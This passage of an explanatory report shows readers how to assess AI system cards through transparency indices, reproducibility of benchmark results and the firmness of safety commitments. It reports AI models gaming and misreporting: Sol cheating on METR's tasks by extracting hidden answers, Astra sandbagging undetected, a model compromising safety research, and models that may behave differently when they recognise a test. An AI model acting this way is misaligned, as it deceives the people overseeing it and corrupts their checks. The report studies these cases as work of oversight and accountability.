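| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Company | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Company | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Company | 35 | −14 |
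| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Researchers | 32 | New |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Company | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Researchers | 26 | New |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | Researchers | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Researchers | 14 | New |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Researchers | 14 | New |

The mean is 40.69, which appears as 40 in some accounts and 41 in others, against 58 in 2024. (The paper also prints 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in places, but only 46 and 31 fit the mean.)

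Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages, earning an average of 15 per cent of the points. They earned 25 per cent on how people use their models, 26 per cent on computing power and 29 per cent on impact. They scored highest on safeguards for customers' products (75 per cent), release details (69 per cent) and acceptable-use policies (69 per cent).

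The results on testing matter more to readers of system cards. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations at release, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published risk evaluations at that point. Three published evidence that their safeguards work. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat their capability tests, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

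### Why the average fell

Most of the 17-point fall occurred because the researchers scored a different set of companies in 2025. The nine companies that appear in both editions fell by only five or six points on average, from about 55 to 49. The four new companies averaged 21.5, which pulled the 2025 mean down from 49 to 41. Without the companies that have since left the Index, the 2024 mean would have been about 55 rather than 58.

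Those five or six points can't all count as lost transparency either, because only nine questions stayed the same from 2024. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36 from older ones, often making them stricter. In 2024, for example, a company earned a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for.

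The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a web page by Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs the Index. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped submitting them. Reports prepared by the researchers scored about half as high as those prepared by companies, partly because only a company can disclose information it has never published.

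Still, some companies did disclose less than before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. But the drop from 58 to 40 greatly overstates the decline across the industry.

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) nevertheless cites the larger figure, the 17-point fall, as evidence that companies have not improved, although IBM and Writer improved a lot. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) puts the fall in its headline but warns that the criteria changed. Published on 13 October 2026, it still treated the 2025 edition as the latest. Until a 2026 edition appears, the Index's scores apply to models such as o3 and Grok 3, which the companies have long since replaced.

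### The AI Transparency Atlas

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documents for five leading models (Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5) and 100 model cards on Hugging Face. They found 947 different section names. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 headings, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. A reader who searches a card for one expected heading can therefore easily miss information that is there.

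More than 90 per cent of the Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs. About 65 per cent mentioned safety evaluation and about 60 per cent mentioned bias, though often only superficially. About 20 per cent covered interpretability, or how far people can understand the model's inner workings. Islam and Zaman report that research on model repositories over time has found lasting gaps in information about datasets, bias and licences.

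Mamirov and colleagues then built an automatic scorer and ran it on 50 models for less than $3 in total. Their checklist has eight weighted sections, including safety evaluation (25 per cent of the score) and critical risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks (20 per cent). For each item, the scorer searches the public web for documentation. Three language models then label what it finds as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the scorer uses the majority label.

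The largest gaps were in tests for deception, hallucination (made-up facts) and child safety, where the 50 models lost 148, 124 and 116 of a possible 200 points, or 74, 62 and 58 per cent. The size of a gap also depends on how many points the item is worth. Each of these three is worth 4 points per model, but results from red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, are worth only 1, so the models could lose at most 50 points on them.

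The exercise is cheap enough to repeat with every release, but Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human scorers. The Index's agent sometimes returned information that only seemed relevant, and three language models might all accept the same irrelevant passage. The scores are more useful for deciding where to look than for proving that something is missing.

### xAI's two scores

Mamirov and colleagues put xAI at about 80 per cent, along with Microsoft and Anthropic. Wan and colleagues, who asked different questions, gave xAI 14 out of 100, tied with Midjourney for the lowest score.

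| | Index | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| xAI model | Grok 3 | Documents reviewed include the card for Grok 4.1, from November 2025 |
| Share of points for the model's risks and safeguards | 10 per cent | 49 per cent |
| Share for training data | 20 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Marking | A point only if the answer meets a specific requirement | Detailed, mentioned or absent |
| Scorers | Two researchers | Three language models |

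xAI's card for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dangerous uses, which carry a lot of weight in the Atlas. Most of the Index concerns other things, such as data, computing power, users and company policies. Suppose a developer answered every question on the model's risks and safeguards perfectly and published nothing else. It would get 49 points from the Atlas and 10 from the Index.

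xAI may also have improved. It earned nothing on risks or safeguards in the Index, which scored an older model, and by November it had published a card that dealt with both. The marking probably widened the difference too, since a language model may call an answer detailed when it would fail the Index's narrower test.

A completeness score is therefore the share of one checklist that a company's documents cover, under one set of marking rules. It doesn't measure how safe the model is or whether the disclosures are true. IBM's 95 is an achievement in openness, but it doesn't mean Granite is safer than Claude. For a buyer who cares about child safety, the result for that item is more useful than either total.

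Even when companies disclose fully, readers may not be able to compare them. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) used five indicators to check how Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI report on whether a monitor can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. All three publish results, but Anthropic defines some of the measures differently. A checklist would show the topic as covered at each company, but a reader couldn't rank the companies.

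### Why companies withhold information

The most common reason given for withholding information is competition. Anthropic gave the same answer to 27 of the Index's 100 questions, saying that the information was proprietary and that withholding it would "protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google was more specific, arguing that exact figures for computing power, combined with the number of parameters and a summary of the data, could let a rival work out its methods.

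Google has a reasonable objection to publishing exact figures, but it could still publish a range. A company that accepts that SB 53 covers its model has already revealed that it used more than 10^26 operations. The example of IBM and Writer, which publish their computing figures and are still in business, only partly answers Google's objection. IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at only about $10 million, and a company that spends far more on a model has more to lose by helping rivals copy it.

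Preventing misuse is a stronger reason to withhold information, but it applies to less material. Even for a bioweapons test, a company can usually publish the number of questions, the score and the qualifications of the people who took part, since none of these would help an attacker much. Google also argues that details of its training data could help someone poison that data by planting harmful material where the company will collect it. This is a reason to withhold some individual sources, but it hardly justifies withholding the mix of languages.

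Security is a reason to keep some defences secret. But 8 of the 13 companies in the Index, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their models' weights from theft in enough detail to earn the point. Wan and colleagues think companies can give this much detail with little or no loss of security.

Companies mention legal liability less often as a reason for withholding information. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure about training data, and that publishing risks could bring more lawsuits from people a model has harmed. Legal liability is a good reason for a company to withhold information, but for everyone else it is close to a reason for disclosure, because the people who might sue are the ones who most need the information.

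Documentation also takes time. One company told the Index's researchers that its team was too busy to write a report. The seven companies that did write one had four weeks, with up to two more if they asked. Writing a report in that time is a modest burden for a company that trains frontier models, though small developers can more reasonably say they lack the time. A developer may also have good reason to skip a new test because it is expensive, but expense is a poor reason to withhold the results of a test it has already run.

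### What companies may redact

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. New York's redaction rules need a separate check.

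This duty has a large gap because it covers only material that a developer cuts from a document the law requires. A developer doesn't have to explain the absence of something it never measured or that the law doesn't require. It can also leave out an awkward result by writing a shorter summary of its risk assessments.

The EU's Code of Practice lets companies remove material from their public summaries to protect sensitive commercial information or to keep safeguards effective, though the AI Office still sees the fuller report. But the AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training data, whether or not it signed the Code. A company may be vague about its data in a system card and more specific in that summary, so an auditor should check both.

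Anthropic publishes its risk reports "with some redactions". It gives its training methods and the organisations it works with as examples of the information it protects, but the list isn't exhaustive, and most readers can't tell whether a missing passage fits these examples. An outside reviewer with the full text could check, and could publish the answer if the company allowed it.

### Justified and convenient omissions

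An outsider can rarely prove that a company left something out for a bad reason, but some signs make it more likely.

A good reason for leaving something out is specific to that item. Google's argument about computing power is specific, even if it doesn't justify withholding everything, while Anthropic's sentence could be used to avoid answering almost any question. A developer should also leave out no more than the reason justifies.

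It helps to check whether the company has published the same kind of information before. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024, so it would need to explain why naming one had become dangerous in 2025. Sometimes the explanation is that the product has changed. Mistral scored lower on openness partly because its leading model was no longer one that anyone could download.

Omissions are a worse sign when they mostly favour the company. Far more companies publish capability results, which help to sell the product, than risk results. A single card can also be one-sided, if the company gives exact figures for the tests on which its new model improved and only a sentence for the others.

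These signs are mixed for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has good reason to withhold the working exploits from its cybersecurity tests, since criminals could use them. It could also reasonably keep some details of how its detectors work secret. It has much less reason to withhold the scores that suggest a model has reached a capability threshold, because an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that a model needs, say, 60 per cent on a test whose questions remain secret. OpenAI could argue that no single score is decisive, but it could publish the scores with that caveat.

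Asking the company directly can also help. After seeing their draft scores, the 13 companies in the Index clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 19 questions each. A large customer or a journalist might get a similar response by sending a list of the missing items. Some items will turn out to have been overlooked or published elsewhere. If the company still gives only a general reason for an omission, a reader deciding whether to rely on the model should assume that the missing result might be unfavourable.

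## Testing whether a reported result can be verified

A published result may be wrong, as the HealthBench scores in the GPT-6 Astra card were for nineteen days. An outsider who can repeat a test under the same conditions may catch such a mistake sooner, and can vary the conditions to learn how much the score depends on them.

### What an outsider needs

Repeating a test requires eight pieces of information. The table rates how well Anthropic supplied each one in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic has published newer cards, but outside researchers have examined this one closely. The ratings draw on Anthropic's own text, a summary of the coding tests by Digital Applied (2026), and *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute.

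| Needed | Why it matters | Mark | What the card gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Companies save several versions, called snapshots, during training | Disclosed | Final snapshots, unless noted |
| Safeguard settings | A filter can block a task that the model could do | Disclosed | Whether each test used Mythos 5, without the safeguards, or Fable 5, with them |
| Prompts | Changes in wording can change the score | Partly disclosed | Outsiders can get the public benchmarks but not Anthropic's proprietary tests |
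| Harness | The software, tools and memory management around the model affect what it can do | Partly disclosed | Some headline results depend on internal frameworks |
| Computing budget | A model often does better with more time to reason | Partly disclosed | Maximum effort for most coding tests; some other results need very large budgets |
| Grader | Two people or programs may mark the same answer differently | Partly disclosed | Some evaluation methods are proprietary |
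| Number of attempts | One run may be lucky | Disclosed for coding | An average of five trials, unless noted |
| Human baseline | A score is easier to interpret next to what people achieve | Partly disclosed | For AI research, five examples of Mythos 5 falling short of human researchers |

Academic researchers can get much closer to a full set of the details needed to check a result. *SciExam for ENSO* (2026) tests whether AI agents can build models of the El Niño climate cycle, and lists the agent software and version number for each of twelve systems. Every run used the same task files, prompts, graders and container image (a packaged copy of the software environment). The released files include the harness, the graders, all the scores, and checksums, which are short codes that reveal any later change to a file. But some systems ran through ordinary subscriptions, and a company can change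 the model behind a subscription, so even this test may not be repeatable for long.

Checking a result requires knowing the exact model version, because one name can cover several models. In its card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI warns that the figures for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from those published at launch. According to thezvi, METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing a stronger version is a cautious way to look for danger, but nobody can repeat the test on the released model. Results can also be mislabelled. Two days after publishing the June card, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on the figures for three benchmarks.

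Safeguards can change a model's score even on tests unrelated to the danger they guard against. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench because its cybersecurity filters interfered with harmless tasks.

Outside testers of Fable 5 had a similar problem. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that when a filter flagged a request, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, passed it to the older Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch only in a separate log. Testers using the programming interface got a refusal, which they could count as a failure or retry on Opus 4.8. The article reports that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, recorded a switch on roughly 8 per cent of its tasks. If a model solves 70 per cent of the tasks it answers and refuses 8 per cent,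 it scores about 64 per cent when refusals count as failures, so two careful testers could publish scores about six points apart for the same model.

### The CAISS analysis

CAISS published its full report as *The Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 System card*, and Simula's article gives selected findings. Michael Riegler and five colleagues compared Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They assessed the documentation and did not test the models.

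Simula found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on internal frameworks, proprietary methods or large computing budgets, and others on settings that Anthropic doesn't offer through its public API. The finding is hard to dispute, because Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, and nobody could use Fable 5 either when Simula wrote its article. Anthropic had shut down both models to comply with a US export-control order.

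The second criticism is that Anthropic placed safety regressions beneath a reassuring headline. The card's executive summary supports this only in part.

| CAISS finding, as Simula reports it | Anthropic's executive summary | How well the finding holds |
|---|---|---|
| In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research | No mention. Behaviour "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8" and slightly behind Mythos Preview | Well |
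| Mythos 5 and its safeguards block prompt injection less effectively | "Broadly comparable" to the two older models, with the best result yet on one outside benchmark | Partly |
| The model handles self-harm risks less well | "Some regressions", after a sentence saying that the models perform similarly to earlier ones | Partly, since the summary discloses the decline |
| A background safeguard lowers performance without telling users | No mention | For the card's first version only |

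The sevenfold increase is the best evidence for the criticism. Anthropic covers the institute's alignment tests from page 129 on, which few readers of the summary will reach. But the ratio means little without the underlying rates, which Simula's article doesn't give. The increase could be from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent or from 10 to 70 per cent. The number of cases also matters. If an older model had compromised 1 task in 100 and the new one 7 in 100, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio would run from about 0.9 to 56, which includes the possibility of no change.

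The two accounts of prompt injection can both be true. The record result comes from a single benchmark by Gray Swan. On tests of safety in coding and computer use, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. "Broadly comparable" is a fair description of that score, but it omits that Mythos 5 did worse than one of them.

Anthropic adds that it largely dealt with the self-harm problem by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, the standing instructions for its own app. The summary should have made clear that people who use the model through another company's product don't get that fix.

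The hidden safeguard would have seriously hindered verification. In the first version of the card, Anthropic described measures that limited the model's effectiveness on requests to develop frontier language models and that would "not be visible to the user", so an outsider testing that ability would have measured a weakened model without knowing it. In the revision of 11 June, Anthropic replaced these measures with a visible switch to an Opus model, and its apps tell the user which model answered.

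CAISS found similar limits on reproducibility in the OpenAI and Google cards it reviewed. It rated Anthropic above both for comparing its models with competitors' and for disclosing contamination, but found that Anthropic had stopped giving some details about contaminated training data. Simula's article includes no specific Google result, so that part of the comparison is hard to check.

OpenAI's documentation of GPT-5.5 reportedly shows comparable safety regressions, including one on prompt injection. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi reports that the score on OpenAI's prompt injection test fell from 99.8 per cent for GPT-5.4-Thinking to 96.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, and adds that OpenAI doesn't describe exactly what the test measures. The failure rate therefore rose from 0.2 to 3.7 per cent, but an outsider can't tell which attacks became more effective.

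### How the method changes the number

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a player has to work out without instructions. Its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, ran GPT-6 Astra on it through two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at each level of reasoning effort:

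| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

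The harness affected Astra's score far more than the reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no extra reasoning than in the Standard harness at maximum effort, and the run cost less. In the Standard harness, it scored higher with no reasoning than with a little, so a higher effort setting doesn't always give a higher score.

Both results are valid, but the Standard harness is better for comparing companies because all the models are tested under the same conditions. The higher score is more relevant for judging how dangerous a model might be, since a capable attacker would use the best harness available.

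OpenAI gave the 99.9 per cent score near the top of its launch post without naming the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW in its own launch coverage, then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. In that harness the new model scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

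The result also depends on how the human baseline was set. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level. This median excludes people who gave up, so it describes successful players rather than the public as a whole. At maximum effort in the adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median on 96 per cent of levels. A baseline based on the best players would have been harder to beat.

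ARC Prize documents both approaches in an open-source repository, so outsiders can repeat them if they can afford to. Most results in a system card come with less documentation.

Scoring rules can matter as much as the harness. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

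| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may hide a real ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had no shortcut. Counting it as a success is usually worse, since copying an answer doesn't show that the model can work it out. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

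METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, relying on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but an outsider can't derive it from the time horizon.

Effort settings and figures taken from other sources also affect ordinary benchmark results. According to Digital Applied, the score of Anthropic's June models on FrontierCode Diamond, a coding test, rose from roughly 11.5 per cent at low effort to 30.9 per cent at maximum, while GPT-5.5 stayed near 5 or 6 per cent at every effort level. Anthropic generally took competitors' figures from the competitors' own publications or public leaderboards, and re-ran the tests only in some cases. A table in a model card may therefore compare scores on the same test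 that were produced with different harnesses.

### How much a few attempts can show

Dangerous-capability tests are often long and expensive, so testers may run them only a few times. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", a model has to carry out a 32-step attack across 20 machines. According to gentic.news, the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute published that result in April 2026 and reported 6 of 10 for another version of Mythos Preview in May.

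The success rate doubled from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10, but this is weak evidence of a real difference. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result, is about 7 to 65 per cent for 3 of 10 and about 26 to 88 per cent for 6 of 10.

Fisher's exact test compares the two results directly. Suppose the two versions were equally good, so that the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts. The chance that exactly three of them would fall to the first version and six to the second is

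C(10,3) × C(10,6) / C(20,9) = 120 × 210 / 167,960 ≈ 0.15,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding the splits that favour the second version even more brings the chance to about 0.185. Counting equally lopsided splits in favour of the first version doubles this to 0.37. A gap at least this large would therefore appear in more than a third of such comparisons even if the versions were identical.

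A p-value of 0.37 doesn't show that the two versions are identical. The second may be much better, but ten attempts are too few to tell. If the true rates were 30 and 60 per cent, testers would need 40 to 50 attempts with each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

The same problem affects claims that a model is the first to do something. Anthropic reported in its card for Mythos Preview that no earlier frontier model had completed the range. *How good is Mythos?* objects that this need not mean a large jump, because Opus 4.6 had already come very close. A model with a 10 per cent chance per attempt has about a 65 per cent chance of completing the range at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). If two equally good models with that chance per attempt each made ten attempts, exactly one of them would complete the range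 about 45 per cent of the time.

A run without any success is the most important case for safety. Suppose a model fails all of 20 attempts to build a working exploit. By the 3/n approximation, its true success rate could still be as high as 15 per cent. The exact limit is slightly lower. If the true rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20, and setting that equal to 0.05 gives the one-sided 95 per cent upper limit:

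p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139, or about 14 per cent.

A model that succeeds at an attack once in 20 attempts on average has about a 36 per cent chance of failing 20 times in a row, so "0 of 20" in a model card is poor evidence that the model cannot carry out the attack.

Repeating a benchmark five times, as Anthropic does for coding, reduces the effect of luck in individual runs but not the effect of having few tasks. Five runs of the same 50 tasks are less reliable than one run of 250 different tasks, because the 50 may happen to suit the model.

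### Why "not capable" is harder to show

One genuine success proves that a model can do something, but a failure shows only that it failed with those prompts, tools and settings. Every calculation above assumes that the test drew out the model's real ability. If it didn't, even thousands of attempts would give a more precise success rate for those conditions, but that rate would understate what the model can do.

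A wrong "not capable" finding is also the more dangerous mistake, because it may leave a model without the safeguards it needs. Weak elicitation makes this mistake more likely. Someone who tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3 only in the Standard harness at low effort would have seen a score of 17.5 per cent and might have concluded that it couldn't play these games. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows for this by treating test results as a lower bound. A reader can check how hard the testers tried by seeing whether they used several harnesses, the highest effort setting and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. If the score was still rising at the largest budget they tried, they had not found the model's limit.

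Contamination mostly inflates scores, so it weakens claims that a model is capable. A low score on a contaminated test can be stronger evidence of inability than a low score on an uncontaminated one, because the model failed despite having seen the material.

Contamination can still undermine a "not capable" finding if the finding depends on a comparison with an older model. Suppose the older model could solve 40 per cent of a test's problems unaided but scored 60 per cent because it had memorised some answers. A new model that scores 60 per cent without memorised answers then looks no better, and the company may apply the older model's safety assessment to it. Training data that describes safety tests may also help a model recognise when it is being tested.

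To reduce the chance that a model has already seen the answers, developers use new problems, as OpenAI did with its test of newly disclosed browser flaws. When a model can search the web during a test, they can also block pages that contain the answers. Anthropic published its blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, in the appendix to the June card, so other testers can use it.

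Evaluation awareness is the hardest of the three to correct for. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or do badly on purpose to hide an ability. Either would make it look safer than it is. A strong result on a dangerous task is much less open to this doubt, because a working exploit shows that the model can write one.

Anthropic measures evaluation awareness with an automated judge that scores readings of the model's internal activity from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, takes these figures from the card and criticises Anthropic for giving almost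 no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can make an audit understate how often it would misbehave in real use. Suppose 1 per cent of all audit transcripts contain serious misbehaviour, all of it in the 57 per cent where the judge detected no awareness. The rate among those transcripts is 1/0.57, or about 1.75 per cent, which may be a better guide to real use than the reported 1 per cent. If the judge missed most cases of awareness, and the model was aware in 90 per cent of transcripts and misbehaved only in the others, the rate in those others would be 10 per cent. Awareness could also make the audit overstate the danger, if a model breaks rules because it thinks the scenario is only a game.

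To check whether a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, developers can look for a pattern in its internal activity that appears when it treats a situation as a test. They then suppress that pattern, run the same scenarios again and compare the behaviour. If the model misbehaves more often, the original result was too favourable. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, calls this combination of measurements perhaps the most innovative part of that card, and Anthropic repeated the approach for Mythos 5. However, the suppression may be incomplete or may disturb something else that affects behaviour.

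Another approach is to ask a model to hide what it can do. In the June card, Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could keep a password secret and whether it could deliberately take an action very rarely. If a model fails such tasks, that is some evidence that it couldn't deceive its testers unprompted, although weak elicitation can also cause a failure. If it succeeds, as Astra did when it sandbagged undetected, the developer needs evidence from outside the tests. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research, according to Help Net Security.

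Anthropic warns in the limitations section of its August 2026 *Risk Report* that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's rather obvious misbehaviour. But METR could become more concerned if later models show much less of it, because those models may have learned to avoid detection.

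A company could make these results much more useful without releasing any dangerous prompts. It could publish the rates of misbehaviour in transcripts with and without signs of awareness, the number of transcripts in each group, and the rate after suppressing awareness. If the three rates were close, readers would have more reason to believe the headline figure.

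## Judging whether commitments bind and were kept

A company can report its test results accurately and still fail to act on them as it promised. To check that, a reader has to work out whether the promise was definite enough that the company could break it, then compare it with what the company did.

### Five questions about a commitment

A firm commitment has five features:

- a measurable trigger, such as a score, a date or a release
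- a required action, with "will" or "must" rather than "may"
- a named decision-maker
- a deadline
- a way for outsiders to see a breach

This example applies the five questions to a strong clause and a weak one. The strong clause is from version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, under which Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The weak one is from version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes the clause, under which safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring".

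| Question | Anthropic: risk reports | Google DeepMind: safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable trigger? | Yes: the time since the last report | No: nothing defines "necessary" |
| Required action? | Yes: publish an assessment of the overall risk | No: "may be updated" |
| Named decision-maker? | Only the company as a whole | No |
| Deadline? | Yes: six months | No |
| Can outsiders see a breach? | Yes: no report appears | No: nobody can break a "may" |

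Anthropic published its first risk report with the policy in February 2026 and another in August, so anyone can check the interval between them. But even this clause only requires a report, so one with little detail would satisfy it if published on time.

### SaferAI's scores for twelve frameworks

SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, has used a much longer list of 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In a study revised in March 2026, Stelling and colleagues used these criteria to score the frameworks of twelve companies that had signed the Seoul commitments. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (mostly with safeguards) and governing the process.

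For each criterion, a company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. Firm promises scored higher than optional ones. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it. SaferAI published the reasoning behind all 780 scores.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
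| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
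| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best practices combined | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

These figures come from the study's tables, which sometimes differ from its text. For example, G42's governance score is 42 per cent in the text but 38 per cent in the table, and only 38 per cent fits the company's overall score.

The last row takes the best score that any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all the best-scoring clauses would score 51 per cent, nearly three times the median. The true figure is probably slightly higher, because the combined score for risk analysis is the same as OpenAI's own, even though Meta beat OpenAI on risk tolerance and G42 beat it on security thresholds.

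Governance has the most room for improvement. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board committees and internal audits, so AI companies could adopt these without new research. Yet nine of the twelve companies scored zero on the criterion of having an executive risk officer. Risk analysis is harder to improve by copying other AI companies, since none of them does it well.

The scores should be read with some caution. SaferAI chose a demanding standard, so Anthropic's 34 per cent doesn't mean that it does a third of what is feasible today. The criteria reward the presence of a clause more than its quality, so a company can earn points for a threshold set far too high. Companies outside the five at the frontier had the best score on 24 of the 65 criteria, perhaps because ambitious promises are easier to make for a company that is unlikely to have to act on them soon. SaferAI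 also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

The study is also out of date for Anthropic, the top-scoring company. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026, so the rules they quote from it no longer apply. They scored the August 2025 version of xAI's framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's.

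### Missing risk tolerances and optional promises

No company in the study states its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity. Meta scored highest for defining a tolerance at all, with 22 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13.

OpenAI defines severe harm in numbers but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI gives a figure for misuse, more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind declines to set acceptance criteria for misalignment because it considers its misalignment thresholds exploratory.

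If a company hasn't stated how much risk it will tolerate, it effectively decides this when it chooses its safeguards. Outsiders then have no earlier figure to compare the decision with, and they can't easily tell when the company has become more willing to take risks.

Stelling and colleagues also report that no company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 per cent. That claim seems too strong, because xAI's rule that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries looks like such a standard, though a loose one.

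Many frameworks use optional wording, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", for decisions as serious as pausing development. The best score was 50 per cent on the criterion about halting development when safeguards fall short. OpenAI promises to halt at its Critical level but doesn't address withdrawing a model that customers already use. xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

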